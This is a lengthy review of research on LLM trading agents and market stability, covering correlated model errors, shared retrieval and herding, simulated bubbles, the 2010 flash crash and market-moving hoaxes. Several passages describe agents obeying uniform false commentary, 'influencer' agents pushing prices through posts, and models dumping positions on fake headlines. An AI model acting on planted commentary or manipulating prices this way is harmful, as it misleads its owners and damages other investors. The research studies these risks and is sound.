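order = λ × (fundamental value − price) + r

The first part pushes the price towards fundamental value, and λ (lambda) is the number of shares the agent buys for each dollar of underpricing. The remainder, r, covers everything else that affects the order, such as a recent trend, a shortage of cash or an analyst's opinion. If agents' remainders are independent, they cancel in a large market. If not, the variance formula applies to them, and the floor is ρ times the variance of r.

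Seven models each responded to 64 scenarios with different combinations of underpricing or overpricing, price trends, volatility and analysts' views. The experimenters averaged five answers per scenario, estimated λ for each model and correlated the remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models.

The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models. Ross and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and with scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers. A regression on the pair's average capability and whether the two models shared a provider explained 58% of the variation in correlation using MMLU-Pro and 47% using Chatbot Arena scores. In both cases, capability was a significant predictor and sharing a provider was not. The estimated floor was 0.010, about half of a single model's variance of 0.021. By the effective-number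 formula, any number of models like these would be worth at most about 2.1 independent ones.

Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more providers doesn't address the main cause of correlated trading, but their evidence for this is thin. The appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so a panel of seven contains only three pairs with the same provider. That is too few to rule out a modest effect like the one Kim and colleagues found.

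The link with capability is more convincing because it agrees with the much larger leaderboard data, but it also has weaknesses. Each model belongs to six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent observations. Weaker models may also answer more erratically, which would lower their measured correlation even if their underlying tendencies were as similar as those of stronger models. And a remainder isn't necessarily an error, since two models that both trade less in a volatile market may both be right.

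The paper also sets out what a mixture of models could achieve in theory. Part of r is common to agents of the same model family, with variance σ_a². Another part is common to all agents because they face the same situation, with variance σ_p². The rest is individual noise. If a very large population is split equally among K families, it follows that

floor = σ_p² + σ_a² / K

Using two families instead of one halves the contribution of family habits but does not change σ_p². In the simulated markets, σ_p² arose mainly because agents started with the same portfolios and so ran out of cash or shares at similar times. A false report that every agent reads would also raise σ_p².

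### When every agent reads the same false commentary

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in one share, with prices set by the same δ rule. The share's fundamental value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through the 100 rounds, and dropped to 90 after two thirds. Agents saw the price, its recent history, their own cash and shares, and a noisy estimate of the fundamental value. Each market contained a market maker, noise traders, and agents that all ran on the same model.

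Without added commentary, each increase in the share of noise traders replaced by agents brought the price closer to fundamental value. When agents had replaced all the noise traders, the average gap between price and value was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three, but it had the lowest λ, so it corrected mispricing most slowly. The agents' similarity did no harm here because the estimate they shared was roughly right.

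In the next experiment, every agent read eight pieces of commentary each round. In the neutral version, the commentary was generic and pointed in different directions. Prices still followed fundamental value better than in a market of noise traders alone, and every order pushed the price the right way.

In the false version, all eight remarks said that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. If the fundamental value has just jumped to 120 and the price is still 100, agents should buy. But an agent that believes 120 is 25% too high will value the share at only 96 and sell.

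The average gap between price and value grew with the agents' share of the market. When agents had replaced all the noise traders, the gap was five to seven times as large as in a market with only noise traders. Only 68% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's orders pushed the price toward value, compared with 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's.

That multiple is surprisingly large. A price that never moved from 100 would differ from the fundamental value by about 10 on average, and a price always 30% too low would differ by about 31, three times as much. The agents presumably pushed the price further than the commentary recommended, perhaps because they also sold in response to its fall.

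The result also depends heavily on how the experimenters wrote the commentary. The remarks all agreed, appeared every round, disputed the one number on which the agents based their valuations, and told the agents how to trade. The experiment therefore partly measures obedience, since an agent could go wrong by following instructions without weighing any evidence. In real markets, false reports seldom agree so completely, and better-informed traders, who were absent from this experiment, can profit by trading against them.

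The experimenters ran each commentary condition only three times, and the markets without commentary five times. They also never mixed models within a market, so it is unclear whether a mix of models would have resisted better. The experiment does show that these models will trade against a correct signal if everything else they read recommends it.

### Shared documents and shared optimism

Agents can act more alike even when nothing they read is false. In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, Song varied how many of the documents that agents retrieved were the same. The agents traded cryptocurrencies with the same price data and risk limits, and they did not communicate. As the overlap rose from none to complete, the average correlation between two agents' actions rose from 0.04 to 0.41.

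If 100 agents read the same documents instead of different ones, the effective number of independent agents would fall from about 20 to 2.4. Average profits didn't systematically improve, so there is little sign that the agents were converging on a better reading of the market. When their documents differed, there was almost no correlation between the agents even though they all saw the same price data, so shared text seems to have mattered much more than shared charts. These were backtests, however, so the agents' similar orders had no effect on the market.

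*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) analysed live daily recommendations that Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made separately on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. On 189 occasions, all three recommended either buying or selling the same stock. All three recommended buying in 97.0% of these cases in calm markets and 95.6% after the market had fallen.

Zhang scored each call by whether the stock moved the right way over roughly the next month. The three models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, so together they were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. If three independent voters were each right with probability p = 60.1%, the models' average accuracy, their majority would be right 3p² − 2p³ = 64.9% of the time. The models' actual majority was right 59.9% of the time, no better than one model on its own.

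Models can reach a correlation of 0.96 without reasoning similarly about individual companies, because three models that always say "buy" will be right and wrong together. The 189 cases also leave out every day on which at least one model recommended holding. DeepSeek recommended selling in 27.5% of all its calls, so the models differed more than the unanimous cases suggest. The month-long scoring periods overlap, one person chose the stocks, and the data contain only one major sell-off. A shared preference for buying would still matter in a market where agents trade on such calls, because it would add to demand regardless of the news.

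### Which models end up trading

Even a varied population of agents can produce uniform orders if only some of them trade. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated markets with 15 agents, five on each of three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B). They changed only the wording of a company announcement between conditions.

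One announcement said that the company would cut a fifth of its workforce. When the text gave only the facts, the Mistral agents took 14.0% of their opportunities to trade and placed 17.5% of the orders. A longer text, which explained the consequences and described other traders' reactions, raised these figures to 74.7% and 57.4%. With the longer text, the balance of all the agents' orders over 30 runs changed from 54 more sales than purchases to 55 more purchases than sales.

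Another announcement concerned an issue of new shares. When its text was factual, the Llama agents did most of the trading. The sum of the squares of each model family's fraction of orders, a standard measure of concentration, was 0.655. Its inverse is about 1.5, so the market was only as diverse as one with 1.5 equally active families, although it contained three.

Li and Bandyopadhyay also gave the original version of the share-issue announcement, which included interpretation, to markets where every agent ran on the same model. In every run, the Mistral agents only bought and the Qwen agents only sold. Large standing orders held the price almost still, but without them the same news could have caused a surge in one market and a slump in the other.

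In a preregistered follow-up with six new announcements, the experimenters added one favourable and one unfavourable opinion to identical facts. This shifted an average of 21% of trading decisions from one family to another, and 14% when they repeated the test with different wording. In half of the events, which families gained depended on the wording. The models are much less capable than those Robinhood offers, and the added opinions made the text longer, which may explain part of the change. Even so, a regulator that counts the models in use could miss how few of them are behind the orders on a particular day.

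### Evidence from real order flow

The best evidence from actual trading is about people who consult a chatbot. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studied 21 ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. For each stock, it compared five-minute periods during an outage with the same times on the previous five trading days. Retail investors made 6.3% fewer trades during outages, which suggests that some of them were using ChatGPT to trade.

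Stocks also moved together less during outages. The strongest common pattern in returns explained 11.4% of their variation across the market, compared with 17.0% at other times. Market-wide volatility was 27.5% lower and firm-specific volatility 12.1% lower. The variance formula predicts this if ChatGPT gives many investors the same errors, because shared errors move the whole market instead of largely cancelling out as independent errors do.

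The evidence on orders is weaker. If ChatGPT pushed retail investors onto the same side of the market, the imbalance between their purchases and sales should have shrunk during outages. The size of the imbalance didn't change significantly, though it fluctuated more. It is also hard to see how a 6% fall in retail trades could cut market-wide volatility by more than a quarter. The study has over 1.5 million observations, but market-wide conditions vary only between 21 events, so a few unusual days could strongly affect the results. The data also don't include what investors asked, what ChatGPT answered or which accounts used it.

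The University at Buffalo's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* describes a study that compared firms before and after ChatGPT's release. Where AI could most help investors understand disclosures, retail trading became more aligned and order imbalances grew, but short-term volatility became more stable.

*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a model in which LLMs first make prices more accurate because traders become better informed, but correlated errors erode the gain as adoption spreads. In the variance formula, σ² would fall early on, and a rising ρ would later outweigh that fall. The study used ChatGPT outages to estimate how exposed each firm was, and found that the gains in efficiency peaked about 10.5 months after ChatGPT's launch, around October 2023. Many other things changed in markets during that time, so the timing alone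 can't confirm the explanation.

People can also ignore a chatbot. Spiro tested whether Metaculus forecasters had absorbed the models' errors after ChatGPT's launch and found no significant influence, although the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. When a trading agent's owner has switched approvals off, nobody can reject the model's error before it becomes an order. An outage at one of the suppliers behind Robinhood's agents would therefore be a sharper test than a ChatGPT outage. Agents that depend on that supplier would stop trading at once, and Robinhood's records would show which of its in-app agents they were.

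## How commentary and prices feed each other

Agents can themselves produce misleading commentary when they explain price movements that other agents' trades caused. Suppose a pension fund buys ROAR for reasons unrelated to the company, and the price rises from $50 to $51. An agent's owner asks why the share is up. The agent finds no news but posts a plausible answer, that investors expect a strong quarter. Other agents read the post, raise their estimates of ROAR's value and buy. The price reaches $51.40, which makes the post look correct and gives agents a second rise to explain.

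Each agent may be behaving sensibly given what it has read, but the post contains no information beyond the price rise, so its readers count the pension fund's purchase twice. Unlike traders in an information cascade, these agents can go wrong even while using their own signals, because each price rise generates more text that looks like news.

### When the loop dies out and when it grows

The outcome depends on how large each rise is compared with the one before. Call this ratio r. In the market of 100 traders with δ = $2, suppose each $1 rise leads to commentary that brings in 20 net purchases. These add 2 × 20/100 = $0.40, so r = 0.4. The next round adds $0.16, the one after that $0.06, and the total rise in dollars is

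1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r) = 1/0.6 = 1.67

The pension fund's $1 rise grows to $1.67 in total, and the loop dies out. In the thinner market with δ = $10, the same 20 purchases add $2, so r = 2. The price then rises by $1, $2, $4 and $8 in successive rounds, and the next round would need 160 purchases from 100 traders. A loop with r above 1 stops when agents run out of cash, if not sooner, but by then the price is far from $50.

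Sellers reduce r. If each $1 rise also leads 15 traders to sell because the share now looks expensive, net purchases fall from 20 to 5, and r in the thin market falls from 2 to 0.5. Xia and colleagues likewise explain in their survey that trend followers amplify a price movement, traders who take profits dampen it, and the market's stability depends on which effect is stronger.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, use the same multiplier, 1/(1 − r), but divide r into four parts:

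r = φ × ρ × β / λ′

Here φ (phi) is the share of investors that use AI, ρ is the correlation of their signals, β (beta) is the strength of the feedback, and λ′ is what the paper calls effective price impact. If the price is $10 above fundamental value, the value rises by β × $10 in the next period, for example because a higher share price helps the company to borrow. AI systems then retrain on data that include the change. Commentary plays no part in this feedback, but one can apply the formula to it by letting β stand for the part of a price gap that agents absorb into their valuations after reading explanations of it. This is only an analogy, and nobody appears to have measured β in that sense.

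Meng and Chen estimate that φ = 0.70, ρ = 0.60 and β = 0.28. If λ′ is 0.5, then r = 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.28 / 0.5, or about 0.24. A shock that would open a $10 gap between price and value without feedback opens one of about $13 with it, because successive rounds add $10, $2.35, $0.55, $0.13 and so on.

Suppose instead that more investors use AI, their signals are more alike and the feedback is much stronger: φ = 0.9, ρ = 0.8 and β = 0.75, with λ′ still at 0.5. Then r = 1.08, and successive rounds add $10, $10.80, $11.66, $12.60 and increasing amounts after that. The multiplier formula gives −12.5, which is meaningless because the sum grows without limit.

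Meng and Chen put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes losses in extreme events 18% to 54% larger. These values are far from a runaway loop, but the multiplier rises steeply as r approaches 1, reaching 5 when r is 0.8 and 10 when r is 0.9. If β is zero, the multiplier is 1 however similar the agents are. Correlated errors still make prices less accurate in that case, but without feedback they aren't magnified from round to round.

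The estimates provide little evidence about trading agents. Meng and Chen inferred φ from the growing similarity of institutions' portfolios in quarterly filings, and β from how slowly gaps between prices and estimated values close. They acknowledge that such gaps may also persist because investors are learning rationally. The model assumes a single asset, a competitive market maker, and traders whose orders are proportional to the mispricing they perceive.

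The role of λ′ is also confusing, because the paper describes λ both as price impact and as market depth, which are opposites. The formula divides by λ′. If λ′ is price impact, a larger impact weakens the loop, whereas in the ROAR example a larger δ strengthened it. Dividing by depth makes sense, because a deep market absorbs orders. For commentary that leads to purchases, it is safer to assume that r is higher in thin markets.

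### A stock market with a social network

*TwinMarket* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which agents both trade and post. Its main runs used 100 GPT-4o agents, with personalities based on the profiles and trades of real users of Xueqiu, a Chinese investment forum. The agents traded shares in the 50 large companies in a Shanghai index over five simulated months, starting in June 2023. Each day an agent read news and posts, looked up information and placed orders. It could also write, repost or vote on posts. It then revised its beliefs about the market based on what had happened.

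The network linked agents that had recently made similar trades, and each agent saw its neighbours' most popular recent posts. A post stayed influential for about two weeks. Each agent therefore mostly read the views of agents that had made similar trades, which makes it easy to mistake their agreement for evidence that the trades were right.

In one episode, early optimism led agents to buy, the rising price strengthened their optimism, and then the price and optimism fell together. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but prices and beliefs can also move together because both respond to the same news.

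The rumour experiment is more informative because it deliberately changed one thing. Yang and colleagues gave the day's main news to the best-connected agents, then repeated the run with exaggerated, negative headlines. Agents in the rumour run valued shares 27.5% lower on average. The ratio of selling to buying rose from 0.495 to 0.997, and prices fell noticeably while prices in the control run stayed stable. Selling had only risen to about the level of buying, though Yang and colleagues call this panic. Prices presumably fell because buyers were offering less.

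Both runs kept the social network, so they show what the rumours did but not how much of the damage came from agents repeating them. The market also held only one auction a day, so a price change could not affect the next price until the following day, while in a live market commentary and prices could affect each other many times in a day.

Another test did not support the fear that similar agents make markets unstable. When every agent had the same strategy and biases, extreme price movements became rarer, perhaps because a bubble also needs some traders to react to others. Kurtosis, a measure of how often extremes occur, fell from 5.24 to 3.58, compared with 7.26 in the real data and 3 for a normal distribution. The simulated index also stopped resembling the real one, and the correlation between them fell from 0.77 to −0.61.

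Yang and colleagues later expanded the population to 1,000 agents. All of them were on the network, and between 10% and 80% traded each day. The simulated index followed the real one more closely as more agents traded. This is some evidence that the simulation is realistic, but GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the events of 2023.

### Messages in an order-book market

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a market with a persistent order book, so agents could leave offers standing from one round to the next. Each agent was given a short role description, such as value investor, momentum trader or market maker, and gave reasons for every order. The share paid an expected dividend of $1.40 a round and cash earned 5%, so the fundamental value was 1.40 / 0.05 = $28.

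In two 15-round runs, eight GPT-4o agents traded from a starting price far from the correct value of $28. In the run that started at $14, the price rose towards $28. In the run that started at $56, it stayed well above $28, and many agents' own valuations stayed high too. The agents may have treated the high price as evidence of a high value, but the mix of agents also favoured overpricing, because two of the eight were instructed to be optimistic and none to be pessimistic.

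The agents followed their instructions even when doing so lost money, so r, and therefore the loop, depends partly on what owners write in their prompts. A thousand agents told to follow trends will keep buying into a rise that a person might have begun to doubt.

Slides by Lopez-Lira from November 2025 describe a market in which agents could also post public messages. It had two "influencers" that tried to move the price through their messages, four herd followers, two value investors and a contrarian. The share started at its fundamental value of $28. The influencers posted that it was undervalued, and the herd followers bought it and repeated the claim. One follower's private explanation for posting was that it wanted to "reinforce the bullish sentiment" and push the price higher. The contrarian warned that the share was overvalued, but this had little effect.

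By round 2 the price had reached $30.80, 10% above value, and herd followers were citing "collective sentiment" as a reason to buy. The value investors sold. The influencers then announced that the share was overvalued, the followers changed their minds as well, and the rise reversed within the five rounds.

The followers' role is the most relevant to ordinary commentary. They began as readers, then produced some of the sentiment that they and others cited. But their prompts made them susceptible to social influence, so the run shows that the loop can operate, not that agents would start it without such prompts. Lopez-Lira presents no matching run without the messages, so some of the 10% might have occurred anyway.

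### Do agents create bubbles?

A bubble is a long rise in price well above fundamental value, usually followed by a fall. Since the 1980s, economists have produced bubbles in the laboratory by letting people trade an asset whose value they could calculate. Two research teams have run this kind of experiment with language models, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025; first circulated as *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*) reports on three experimental markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the model in each market, and compares them with 19 markets of people. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares. Each period, a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, cash earned 5% interest, and a single auction set the price at which the most shares would change hands. After 30 periods,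 each share converted to 14 units of cash, so its fundamental value was 14 throughout (the average dividend of 0.7 divided by the interest rate of 0.05).

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) tested 14 models in nearly the same market over 20 periods and concluded that agents reproduce classic human patterns, including bubbles. The table shows the mean squared gap between price and fundamental value in markets where all the agents ran on one model.

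| Traders | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 18.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 27.6 |
| Most accurate model | 0.54 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.001 (DeepSeek V3) |
| Least accurate model | 26.4 (GPT-3.5) | 113.8 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| People | 429.8 | None took part |

The square root of each figure gives the typical gap between price and fundamental value, in units of cash. The gap was about 21 for people, on a share worth 14, and about 11 for Llama 3.1 70B, the worst model in either study. It was 0.6 or less for six of Ouyang and Sui's 14 models. The two studies therefore partly agree on the size of bubbles, in that most models stayed much closer to fundamental value than people did.

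Ouyang and Sui base their claim of human likeness more on how the agents behaved. After a 10% price rise, agents raised their forecast of the return over the next ten periods by about 4 to 6 percentage points, although the fundamental value never changed. Agents with higher forecasts were more likely to buy, and when buy orders exceeded sell orders, the price tended to rise in the next period. These steps form a feedback loop without public commentary, since the agents saw prices but not each other's reasoning. Posts explaining each rise would add to this existing tendency.

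The agents' private notes also suggest that some bubbles involved deliberate speculation. When the price was above 14, the agents more often wrote about buying an overpriced share to sell it to someone else later. Another language model scored the notes for this reasoning from 0 to 1, and the average score was about 0.21 higher during bubbles.

### Model, prompt or market design

The choice of model explains much of the variation within each study. Llama 3.1 70B had a mean squared gap of 113.8, while the later Llama 3.3 70B had one of 0.05. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Ouyang and Sui's markets. The choice of model cannot explain the difference between the studies, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o appear in both and had gaps about 35 times as large in the second. Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, which might account for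 part of that difference.

Differences in market design explain even less. The markets had the same starting portfolios, dividends, interest rate, final payment and auction rule. The main difference was that Henning and colleagues' market ran for 30 periods rather than 20. Leaving out the last ten periods would have raised their mean squared gap by at most half, even if their prices in those periods had been perfect.

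Prompts can change prices enough to produce a 35-fold difference in squared gaps, which requires only a sixfold difference in the gaps themselves. Ouyang and Sui added instructions to every agent that either encouraged or discouraged a particular way of thinking. Their results table gives no unit, but the figures appear to be average prices. The average was 16.96 without extra instructions, 22.28 when agents were told to chase momentum, and 22.53 when they were told to believe that a new era justified higher prices. It was 14.73 when they were told to rely on fundamental value instead of past trends. The average premium over 14 therefore ranged from 0.73 to 8.53, a nearly twelvefold difference.

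Encouraging or discouraging herding had no significant effect, probably because agents could not see one another's opinions. The result might well differ on a platform where agents can read each other's posts.

Ouyang and Sui's original prompt, however, should have produced smaller bubbles than Henning and colleagues' prompt. It told agents that they were rational and that the share was worth exactly 14 at all times. Henning and colleagues told agents that shares would convert to 14 and warned against paying more near the end, but left them to work out the value in earlier periods. But Ouyang and Sui's prompt listed only the last three periods of prices, which may have drawn attention to recent trends.

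Chance may also have contributed to the gap. Henning and colleagues ran three markets that mixed all six models, and one produced a bubble while prices in the other two stayed near 14. If a given model's markets form bubbles a third of the time, a set of three will have no bubbles about 30% of the time. Differences in prompts and too few runs are therefore the most likely explanations for the gap, but neither team tested them directly. Running one fixed version of GPT-4o many times under both prompts would settle much of the question.

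Bubbles also depend on which models trade together. In Ouyang and Sui's mixed markets, a steady model sometimes restrained a bubble-prone one, but in other pairings the bubble was about as large as when the bubble-prone model traded alone. *Machine Spirits* (2026), which studied agents that forecast prices, found that bubbles could form even when bubble-prone models were in the minority. Some advanced agents started from fundamental value and switched strategy once they could see from prices that it wasn't working. A model that prices a share correctly among copies of itself may therefore follow a trend that other models have started.

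### What simulations can show about live markets

These experiments show that agents can create bubbles without an outside shock, and that instructions can make the bubbles larger or smaller. They can't show how often this will happen in live trading, which is why Xia and colleagues treat simulated markets as exploratory. Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded coordination between firms' agents in a live market.

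Mispricing could be larger or smaller in live trading than in the laboratory. The bubble experiments gave agents an asset with a constant value that they could calculate with one division. Nobody can calculate ROAR's value so easily, so agents trading it will probably rely more on prices and on what others say about them. In the markets of Ross and colleagues, agents received a direct estimate of value every round, which may also explain why they corrected mispricing so well when commentary was neutral. But ROAR has professional investors who can bet against an inflated price by short selling, which the bubble experiments did not allow.

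How much commentary contributes is the least certain part, because none of the results above comes from running the same market with and without agents' posts. The software-run prediction market described earlier could test this, since experimenters can switch its comments on and off. However, its contracts pay out on a known date, which limits how long a feedback loop between commentary and prices can last.

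AI-Trader has the posts, but most of its trades are simulated and so can't move market prices. In a live market, r is the net number of shares bought because of commentary on a $1 rise, multiplied by the price impact per share. A platform could estimate the purchases with the delayed-posts test suggested earlier for copying, and the price impact from order-book data. If commentary on a $1 rise led to net purchases of 2,000 shares, and each 1,000 shares added 20 cents to the price, r would be 0.4.

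## Flash crashes, in real markets and in simulations of agents

A flash crash is a steep fall in price that largely reverses within minutes. It can happen when selling leads to more selling faster than new buyers arrive, much like the feedback loops above but over a few minutes. Nobody appears to have traced one to LLM agents yet, so the evidence comes from crashes that people and older programs caused, and from simulations of agents.

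### The crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell more than 5% in under five minutes, without any news to explain it, and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Investors were already worried about European government debt, and by 2:30 pm the standing offers to buy E-mini contracts had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. The main events, in New York time, were as follows.

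- 2:32 pm: The mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
- 2:41 to 2:44: High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and hold little for long, had accumulated about 3,300 contracts. They quickly sold about 2,000, and the price fell about 3%.
- 2:45:13 to 2:45:27: High-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7%.
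- 2:45:28: Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remained, less than 1% of the morning's level. The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds.
- 2:45:33: Trading resumed, and the price soon began to recover.
- 2:51: Waddell & Reed's program finished selling.
- 3:08: The E-mini was back near its earlier price.

The program sold more when volume was high, as if the market could then absorb more sales. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands six times, and the program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. A sale of 1,000 contracts then adds 6,000 to the volume, and the program sells 540 more in the next minute. Each round of sales is r = 0.09 × 6 = 0.54 times the size of the one before. If each contract changed hands twelve times, r would be 1.08, and sales would grow every minute until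 the order was complete. These numbers are illustrative, but the regulators' staff did find that the program sold faster as volume rose.

The order's size alone can't explain the crash. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the other 40,000 in the six minutes after it, while prices were rising. The difference was the number of willing buyers. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official who worked on the investigation, describes how buy orders fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 at the low point. The gap between the best bid and ask stayed narrow for most of that time, so a trading agent that fetched only the latest quote would have had little warning.

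In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade to study the fast traders. They identified 16 high-frequency accounts by their trading on the three days before the crash, then compared second-by-second changes in the accounts' holdings with changes in price. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. The relationship between their trades and prices was the same during the crash as on the days before, and they bought and soon sold again as usual.

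An agent could therefore pass every test in a calm market and then deepen a crash by behaving the same way.

### The pause and the second wave

The crash spread to individual shares because some traders bought cheap E-mini contracts and sold the matching shares. As prices dropped, many market makers' programs stopped automatically. Their operators told Berman's team they couldn't tell whether the prices were real or a data error, and many stayed out. Some sell orders then met only stub quotes, which firms post far from the market price to satisfy a duty to keep quoting. Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 to one cent and recovered to $39.51 in about four minutes. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

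Each firm had a good reason to pause, but they paused at different times and under different rules. Berman compared the result to a stadium where half the crowd stands and the other half sits.

The exchange's own pause, by contrast, stopped everyone trading the E-mini at once. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the pause started automatically if a chain of stop orders, which sell once the price falls to a set level, threatened to push the price outside a range of six index points. During the five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, and an auction then set a new starting price. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with bringing buyers back and starting the recovery.

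Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, were less sure. The usual link between E-mini prices and orders for SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, didn't return until about 2:55. They also found that public reports of SPY trades arrived later and later as prices fell. The recovery began just after the delay reached 90 seconds, when the data feed began to label the reports as late. Perhaps traders returned because they could again tell old prices from new ones. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and Berman's interviews count against it, since most firms that supplied liquidity used the exchanges' direct feeds. The timing of a single crash can't settle the question, but many shares reached their lowest prices after the E-mini pause, so the pause didn't end the trouble everywhere.

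### How much did Sarao's spoofing matter?

In 2015, US authorities alleged that Navinder Sarao, who traded E-mini contracts from London, had contributed to the crash by spoofing, or placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, which US law forbids. His program typically offered 600 contracts at each of four prices slightly above the best ask, 2,400 in all, to give the impression of heavy selling. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but the plea did not settle whether he had caused the crash.

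Aldrich and colleagues estimated how such orders affected prices on 34 days in 2010 and 2011. An extra 2,400 contracts at those price levels lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent) over the next five seconds. Even if Sarao's orders had lowered the price by that much in every five-second period from 2:41 until the pause, they would have accounted for only about 0.7 of the roughly 500 basis points that the price fell in the crash. The estimated effect was statistically significant only if the sample included the day of the crash. The order book had also looked similarly lopsided on several days in the preceding weeks, without a crash.

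An average over mostly ordinary days may understate what spoofing does when few buyers are left. Aldrich and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out that programs noticed Sarao's orders and withdrew. But the large sale and the thin market are enough to explain the crash, so his part was probably small.

LLM agents might be easier to fool in this way than the fast programs of 2010, because an agent that reads one snapshot of the order book and then deliberates for minutes won't see the orders disappear.

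### Crowded strategies in August 2007

Traders with similar portfolios can also force one another to sell without any false signal. In the second week of August 2007, hedge funds that picked shares with statistical models suddenly lost large sums. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of MIT reconstructed the episode in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* by simulating a simple strategy that bought the previous day's worst-performing shares and bet against the best. From Tuesday to Thursday, the strategy lost almost 7% while the S&P 500 fell only about 1%. The strategy regained nearly 6% on Friday.

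Khandani and Lo suggest that one large fund liquidated its portfolio quickly, probably to raise cash. This moved prices against other funds with similar holdings, which then had to reduce their own positions. Borrowing made this feedback stronger. Suppose a fund owns $500 million of shares, with $100 million of its own money invested. If prices fall 4%, it has $480 million of shares and $80 million of its own money. To return to five dollars of shares for each dollar of its own, it must sell $80 million of shares. Khandani and Lo inferred the original sale from the pattern of returns, without seeing the funds' trades.

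The funds didn't need to read one another's views to end up in the same shares, and neither do agents that run on the same model. Unlike the funds, which had borrowed, a Robinhood agent can spend only the money in its own account, so no lender will force it to sell. But a model that tends to sell once its position shows a loss could produce a similar chain of sales.

The events of August 2007 took days, which also makes them the better comparison for speed. High-frequency firms act in less than a tenth of a millisecond. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, timed TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which several LLM analysts and a risk team debate each trade. One decision took more than 240 seconds even in the fastest configuration, while the E-mini's whole fall in 2010 took about 270. Such agents could not have passed contracts back and forth within seconds,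 as the fast traders did that day. They would have acted more like Waddell & Reed's program, adding large sales to a market that was already short of buyers. Agents that decide with a single call to a model will be quicker, though still much slower than high-frequency firms.

### False reports that moved markets

Text has caused crashes too. On August 25, 2000, a student named Mark Jakob sent a fake press release to the news service Internet Wire, where he had worked. He claimed that the chief executive of Emulex, a maker of computer networking equipment, had resigned, that the company was restating its earnings and that the SEC was investigating. Other news services repeated the story, and Emulex lost $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes. Jakob had sold the stock short, selling borrowed shares to buy back at a lower price. Nasdaq halted trading, the company denied the story, and the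 price recovered most of its loss that day.

On April 23, 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US shares lost $136 billion and regained it within minutes, once it was clear that the report was false. Wang and Saxena attribute the fall to automated systems that acted on one headline. People were also reading the tweet, but the speed of the fall suggests that programs did much of the selling.

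Both reports came through channels that traders trusted, so checking the sender's name would not have caught them. In 2000, people did most of the damage. An LLM might do better than a program that searches for words such as "explosion", because the LLM can notice that no other outlet has the story.

Wang and Saxena tested this with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model managed 300 shares in one company, received recent prices and a report, and had to buy, sell or hold. All three sold all their shares in every decision after a version of the Emulex release. DeepSeek and Gemini also sold in at least 90% of decisions after the AP tweet and after a fake 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna held in 318 of 324 decisions on these two reports, usually with the explanation that the report needed confirmation.

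Testing a model with a famous hoax can be misleading, as Gemini's answers showed. Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions when the tweet named Barack Obama, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. That rose to 96% when the tweet said "the President" instead. Gemini had apparently recognized the event, which wouldn't help it with a new false report.

In the main test, the researchers wrote a new headline, an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. Without a headline, Luna never traded, DeepSeek often sold after large falls if its position was already losing money, and Gemini bought after some falls and sold after others.

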